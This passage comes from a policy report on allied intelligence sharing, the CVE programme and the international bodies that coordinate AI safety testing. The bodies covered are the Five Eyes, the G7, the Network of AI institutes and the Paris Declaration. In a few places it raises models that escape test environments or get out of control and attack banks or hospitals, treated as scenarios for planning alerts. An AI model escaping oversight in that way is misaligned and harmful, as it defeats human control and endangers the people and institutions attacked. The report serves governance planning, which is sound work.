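| CISA told analysts not to report on Russian threats, early 2025 | Unnamed sources | CISA denied it |
| Dutch services shared less with the US, October 2025 | Their two directors, in a newspaper interview | None needed, since they spoke on the record |
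| Britain stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, November 2025 | Unnamed sources | The US Secretary of State called it false, and London declined to comment |
| The US decided to leave several international cyber bodies, January 2026 | A presidential memorandum | The White House said membership did not serve American interests |

The reports about Russia are the most relevant to cyber security. The Guardian wrote that CISA analysts had been told not to report on Russian threats, and that the agency had halted a project on Russia. Digital Watch's *CISA reaffirms its commitment to monitor Russian cyber threats* describes both the agency's denial and the reported order to Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. That order reportedly did not apply to the NSA. American newspapers linked the order to Trump's attempt to bring Russia into talks on ending the war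 in Ukraine.

Later events fit CISA's denial better than the Guardian's report. CISA acted on the July 2026 advisory about Russian router attacks the day it came out. But that was more than a year later, so it doesn't show what managers told analysts in early 2025. Any instruction might have been brief, informal or limited to one team.

The Dutch case is the best evidence that an ally has changed what it shares with the United States. The heads of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they sometimes no longer shared information they would once have passed to the Americans. They were worried about political use of intelligence and about human rights. They gave no examples, so it is unclear whether any of the withheld information concerned hacking.

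The British case involves a narrower kind of information. CNN reported that Britain feared its intelligence would help the American military carry out strikes that Britain considered illegal. If that is right, Britain objected to a particular use and had no general reason to stop sending warnings about routers. The Ukraine pause also concerned military intelligence, although it showed how quickly the United States could cut off a partner that depended on it.

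The bodies that the United States decided to leave include the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build up their cyber defences, and a centre in Helsinki that studies threats such as sabotage and disinformation. Neither issues joint advisories, assigns identifiers to software flaws or recognises certificates, so the US withdrawal will affect training and diplomacy more than the daily exchange of warnings. Forum members with small cyber agencies may lose the most.

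### Safeguards and what they cost

Allies cannot make a government share, but they can arrange their work so that less of it stops when one does not.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Do AI institutes have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating leadership | Less continuity, and some members lack staff to lead | Partly: the lead passed from the US to Britain, and others have led tests |
| Copies of shared data in several countries | More places for secrets to leak | Partly: some software is public, but private tests and logs may not be |
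| Money from more than one state | Slow bargaining over control | Apparently not for joint work, since each pays for its own |
| Documents that no single member can block | Less evidence and less authority | Yes for testing methods, but not for most unreleased models |

Rotating the lead role works only if the next leader has already done the job. A country that has co-sealed ten advisories has practised reviewing drafts, but not collecting comments from fifteen agencies and deciding when to stop taking them. Each lead agency could therefore name a deputy from another country to draft part of the text and hold the contact list. This would take some staff time, which smaller agencies might need larger ones to fund.

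Members can easily keep copies of public information such as CVE records. It is harder to agree beforehand who may issue new CVE numbers if MITRE cannot. Members could reserve blocks of numbers for a European and an Asian organisation, and agree that if a flaw receives more than one number, the first published stands and later ones become cross-references. Originator control may forbid copying details of unpatched flaws or logs of dangerous AI tests. Where copying is allowed, every extra copy gives spies another place to break into, so two well-protected copies are probably better than ten.

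The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a broader change to the CVE programme, a Global Vulnerability Catalog that several governments would fund and govern. The catalog would assign numbers and keep the basic records, and national or regional databases would add whatever their own users needed. The programme's annual budget is not public, and the old $57.8 million contract also covered other work, so the contract may be a poor guide to the annual cost. If that whole sum had paid for one year of the programme, ten governments could have replaced it for less than $6 million each. Raising the money would probably be easier than persuading the United States to give up control of a programme it built and has always paid for.

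A program with several funders can still depend too heavily on one of them. If the United States paid 70% of the budget and nine others shared the rest, an American withdrawal would stop most of the work. A reserve equal to one year of the largest member's share would give the others time to replace that money. Governments dislike leaving money unspent, but this reserve would guard against the kind of failure that nearly happened in April 2025.

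Drafters need to plan for a member withholding its evidence, even if a clause says that no member can block the document. If half the evidence comes from the NSA, the NSA can stop publication by refusing permission to use it. The drafters could mark which member supplied each paragraph and check early whether the advice would still make sense if any one member's contribution were removed. They would often end up relying more on companies' public findings, as the April advisory did. A missing American seal could also become news and distract readers from the advice.

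The AI institutes are well prepared for a member to cut back or withhold, since they ran two joint exercises without the United States in 2025. They could do so because they tested models that anyone could download or that they could already access. No drafting rule would have helped a foreign institute test Anthropic's closed models during the June 2026 restriction. To keep working through a restriction like that, institutes would need either a standing exemption for allied testers or capable models from other countries.

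After each joint advisory, the agencies could also compare the dates on which they first learned of the threat, which would help them detect withholding. A partner that learned late once might just have received a slow email, but one that was always last would have reason to ask why. Some agencies would refuse to share exact dates because these might reveal a source, but they could give the month instead.

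### The case for leaving it alone

Some people think all this is an overreaction, and they have considerable evidence. The CVE programme ran without interruption, and CISA says it has supported the programme for more than 25 years "without fail". Joint advisories continued through layoffs, a funding lapse and quarrels over Ukraine. In late 2026 the NSA told its British counterpart about newly discovered weaknesses in cryptography, which are among the most sensitive kinds of cyber information. The Dutch cyber security centre worked on CISA's July guide nine months after the heads of Dutch intelligence said they were sharing less.

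One reason to expect this durability is that engineers in different countries often face the same attackers using the same flaws, and each gains from hearing about them early. Ministers can argue in public about tariffs while their analysts keep exchanging attackers' addresses. A redesign might cause the damage it is meant to prevent, since five rival databases could confuse defenders more than one database with an uncertain budget.

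This argument is strong for joint advisories, which already have several capable leaders. It is weaker for the CVE programme, which survived through luck and a last-minute decision by one agency. The surviving cooperation is also the part that outsiders can see. Nobody can count the warnings that Dutch or American officials decided not to send, and governments would keep publishing guidance even after they had stopped sharing anything more sensitive.

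The argument is weakest for AI institutes, whose staff have worked together for about two years. The White House's request in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers showed that politics could directly affect the technical work. The institutes could respond without building a treaty organisation, starting with a yearly drill in which the largest contributor sits out and the others try to finish a joint test, find the necessary logs and publish the result. The Network has already done something close to this by accident, and a planned attempt would show which passwords, datasets and people its members had forgotten they needed.

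## Choosing who should coordinate

Someone has to decide who the members are before institutes can rehearse for a member's absence. During 2026, governments discussed AI coordination in several overlapping groups, and some governments asked for a new one.

| Body | Members | Power over developers | Access to secrets | What it promised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | None as a group | Long-established classified channels | To work with industry on "timely access" to frontier models |
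| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US, with the EU | None as a group | Depends on which members are talking | To seek a common approach to sharing information on risks and incidents |
| The Network | Ten, including Kenya, Singapore and South Korea | None | Some members test unreleased models by agreement with developers | More guidance on testing, especially of AI agents |
| Proposed international institution | Undecided | Undecided, though it might set standards and help verify compliance | Undecided | Nothing, since it does not exist |

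None of the existing groups can order a developer to hand over a model. Individual members can if their own laws allow it, so a coordinating body would mostly help governments use national powers and voluntary agreements together.

### The Five Eyes ministers in Sydney

The five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25–26 August. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), covered AI among many other subjects, including terrorism, scam centres, drugs and security at the Olympics.

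The ministers discussed which characteristics of an AI model "may require additional government scrutiny", but they did not publish a list. If all five governments agreed that a model able to break into a hospital network unaided needed more scrutiny, developers would know what to expect in each country. The ministers also exchanged lessons from tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis.

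Their firmest commitment was to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models". They did not say who would get access or how early. Within a month, British testers temporarily lost early access to new American models.

The ministers who met in Sydney also do not run the main AI institutes. Britain's belongs to the Cabinet Office and CAISI to the Commerce Department. The British institute might therefore have to pass an alarming test result to another department in London before the result could reach the United States through this group.

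### The G7's four channels

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, chaired by France. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the chair's statement from the Japanese government's translation. The ministers saw a need for a coordinated approach to identifying, understanding and sharing information about risks and incidents involving frontier models. They worried about models behaving in unintended ways that could lead to a loss of control, and about people using models for cyber attacks or chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

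The G7 already has working groups on digital policy, cyber security, cyber risks to finance, and cyber diplomacy. If an escaped model broke into several banks, all four might start separate conversations about it. The ministers therefore considered a high-level group that could link them, particularly in a serious and fast-moving case. This was only one option, and the United States, which opposes new AI institutions, is due to chair the G7 next, in 2027.

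The ministers mostly preferred to use work already under way, including that of the Network and international standards bodies. They also mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative in which developers voluntarily publish reports on how they follow a code of conduct. 春夏冬 notes that 31 organisations had reported by October 2026, up from 19 in the first round. These reports help outsiders compare companies' practices, but they do not replace a warning about a particular model.

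G7 groups can also write general guidance. In October, HM Treasury (2025) published a statement on AI by the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which deals with finance. The group encouraged governments to monitor developments, work with companies and universities, and address new cyber risks.

The G7 might be more valuable as a place to negotiate access. Leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for American models at their June summit in Evian, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The Commerce Department's restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force at the time, so the other six members had reason to raise access. But when the department exempted some "trusted partners" nine days after the summit, Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations.

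### The Network and proposals for something stronger

The Network has the most relevant expertise of these groups, because its members run evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's July meeting also included industry leaders and civil society organisations. That openness helps when members discuss how to grade an AI agent, but nobody would want to describe an unreleased model's dangerous abilities at such a meeting.

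Other leaders want a body with more authority. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared in September with signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission. It asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain capability thresholds. It also asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access.

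The request is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, because the leaders addressed it to companies and did not say who would make them comply. They also did not propose letting the new institution demand a model or stop its release.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of signatory countries had risen to 21 by the next day, but that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Most of the leading AI developers are in those six countries.

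Canada, which did sign, has a more specific idea. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release, as BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports. It would be patterned on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators. The FSB makes recommendations but leaves bank examinations to national regulators, so a body that tested AI models itself would go considerably further.

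Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common principles and standards for AI, as Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, promised the UN General Assembly (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026)). The G20 includes China, India and the African Union, so it could give an agreement much wider support. The resulting "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). On 30 November, Burnham urged nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)).

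Getting everyone to agree will be hard. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised AI with President Xi Jinping in November. The Canadian account of their meeting promised closer cooperation but gave no mechanism or date, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

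### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting on 9 November with about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. Companies signed the resulting declaration alongside governments, which sets it apart from the other agreements. The full text is in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

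| Subject | What the signatories promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | Which results would be unacceptable |
| Findings | To publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Developers | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models they control | How much outside testing is "appropriate and proportionate" |
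| Alerts | To share information and develop early warning systems | Whether they need a new mechanism, and what it would cover |
| Whistleblowers | Secure and confidential channels, provided by governments | How long governments have to set them up |

The promise to publish findings is among the most useful. If Britain and Canada reported their tests in the same format, each could more easily see whether the other had tested the same version of a model under similar conditions. The signatories also said the Network could help make methods and results more comparable. Results about biological weapons or unreleased models would presumably count as sensitive, so they would still have to be shared another way.

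The signatories want alerts to build on "existing incident-response arrangements, including cybersecurity arrangements". This is probably the clearest support heads of government have given to borrowing from the cyber agencies.

The signatories also "recognize the value" of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", though that wording commits them to very little. Such signals could include a model escaping its test environment without hurting anyone, which California and New York would often not require a developer to report.

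The developers' promise to shut down models when necessary extends to training and internal use, so it covers models the public doesn't know about. Their promise on outside testing is weaker, because they will support independent evaluators only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic could keep that promise and still agree to an American request to withhold a model from British testers.

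*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak. The criticism is fair. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise requires nothing in a country without such standards. They also set no common limit on risk.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both include "verification" among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian version, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits the word. Canada may have posted an earlier draft, but the signatories should settle which text they signed before anyone relies on it.

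### Who signed in Paris

On the first day, the Canadian page listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, whose prime minister had joined Macron's call (Prime Minister's Office, *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026).

Nine companies were on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list included Sakana AI, a Japanese company, but the Dutch one did not. The Canadian page also named four civil society signatories: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

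Among the Five Eyes, Australia, New Zealand and the United States were not on either list. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. Google and Meta also did not sign. Of the six companies in September's White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris.

A missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition. Australia's prime minister had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier, and its demands were in some ways stronger than those of the Paris text. The Paris text also remained open to new signatories.

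| Country | Five Eyes | G7 | Network | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris, 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Zealand | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
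| Germany | No | Yes | Through the EU | Yes | No |
| Kenya | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Canada is the only country with a "yes" in every column. It can talk to all these groups, although originator control would still limit what it could pass from one to another.

### Trust, reach, American involvement and authority

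Supporters of a small group argue that governments share more with partners they know. The ministers in Sydney appealed to their "shared history of trust and cooperation", and the American briefing to Britain about cryptography suggests that this trust has practical value. But most of the AI models the other members want to test are American, so the Five Eyes channel may work mainly as a secure way for four countries to receive whatever Washington decides to send. Defenders can point out that Britain got the September request reversed within weeks by lobbying privately. They can also argue that the group could prepare a shorter warning for Japan or Germany with the source and method removed.

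The Call for Control puts more weight on reach, and calls for countries in all regions to have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Wider participation could also make a finding more credible. A Kenyan ministry might suspect commercial motives when Britain and America criticise a Chinese model, but would have less reason to if Kenya's own institute had read the logs. Critics usually object that every extra member could leak a secret or delay a document. Supporters can reply that a country without AI companies mostly needs information that isn't very secret, such as which model is dangerous and what its hospitals should do. The existing Network is only a start, because it has one African member and none from Latin America.

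The American government wants to avoid new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that, before a G20 meeting in September, a White House official said Washington would press other members not to create any. Voluntary technical work appeals to other governments partly because it keeps the United States involved. CAISI can talk to the EU AI Office about how to run a test, without accepting any rule about the result.

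Critics can answer that the United States can attend without contributing. Bessent attended the Paris meeting without signing, and the United States took no part in two of the Network's three joint exercises. A voluntary arrangement also lasts only as long as the White House wants it to. Still, intermittent American cooperation has produced tests of unreleased models and the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

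People who want a body with authority argue that the institutes depend too much on developers' consent. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline a voluntary test, perhaps when the test matters most. The objection is that the body could not compel companies in the United States or China unless those countries joined, and negotiating with both would take years, if they agreed at all. Even the EU's common scheme for security certificates took nearly five years.

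Their best reply is that governments can use market access as leverage instead. The EU's AI Act applies to American developers that offer models in Europe, and it lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. Other governments could adopt and enforce similar laws, and an international institution could supply a common test. A developer might respond by launching later in those countries or not at all, but that would be expensive if enough large markets took part. This works much less well for a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory in California.

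### Which body for which task

Suppose Canada's AI institute wants to develop guidance on testing AI agents with its allies. The Network is the natural place to do this, because the text contains no secrets and benefits from people who know different languages and laws. American staff can help write it without their government accepting any regulation. If the guidance is about protecting a company's agents from hackers, the cyber agencies should lead, as they did in April, and invite institutes outside the Five Eyes to add their names.

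The second is a confidential finding that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. The official should tell the developer first. If the testing agreement allows it, the official should then tell the British institute through the Five Eyes channels mentioned in the Cabinet Office's October announcement. The whole Network is too large for this, and the G7's high-level group may never exist. The main drawback is that Japan and Germany could hear too late to protect their hospitals. To reduce that risk, the official should ask at the start for permission to send them a short version of the finding.

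In the third case, a model has already escaped and is attacking hospitals. Speed now matters more than secrecy. National cyber response teams have contacts in many more countries than the Five Eyes and know how to send an attacker's addresses within hours, so they should send the alert and include the model's identifier. The G7 would be useful in the next stage if banks, diplomats and several governments became involved. The Network could help beforehand by agreeing how to classify such incidents, so that the first alert would not need a long explanation.

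In the last case, a Canadian ministry wants to rely on a British test of a model already on sale. No group in 2026 committed to making its members accept one another's results. The official would do best with a small agreement between institutes that have watched each other work, using the Network's methods to make their reports comparable. Before Canada could accept British verdicts too, the two countries would need a common requirement. A new international institution could eventually write one, which is probably the best reason to create such an institution.

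A single body would struggle to do all four. One small enough to handle the secret finding would miss most of the hospitals that needed the alert. If the body had the authority to set requirements, the United States might not join, which would weaken the guidance and the early findings.

Using several bodies also has drawbacks, and most of them fall on small countries. New Zealand can receive classified information through the Five Eyes but has no seat in the Network, where members write the testing methods. Kenya is in the Network but not the Five Eyes, so it relies on others to forward warnings. An official who gets an alarming result outside working hours should also not have to work out which of four groups to call. Each government could solve much of this by naming one office that is always on duty and agreeing in advance with its partners what that office will forward and to whom.
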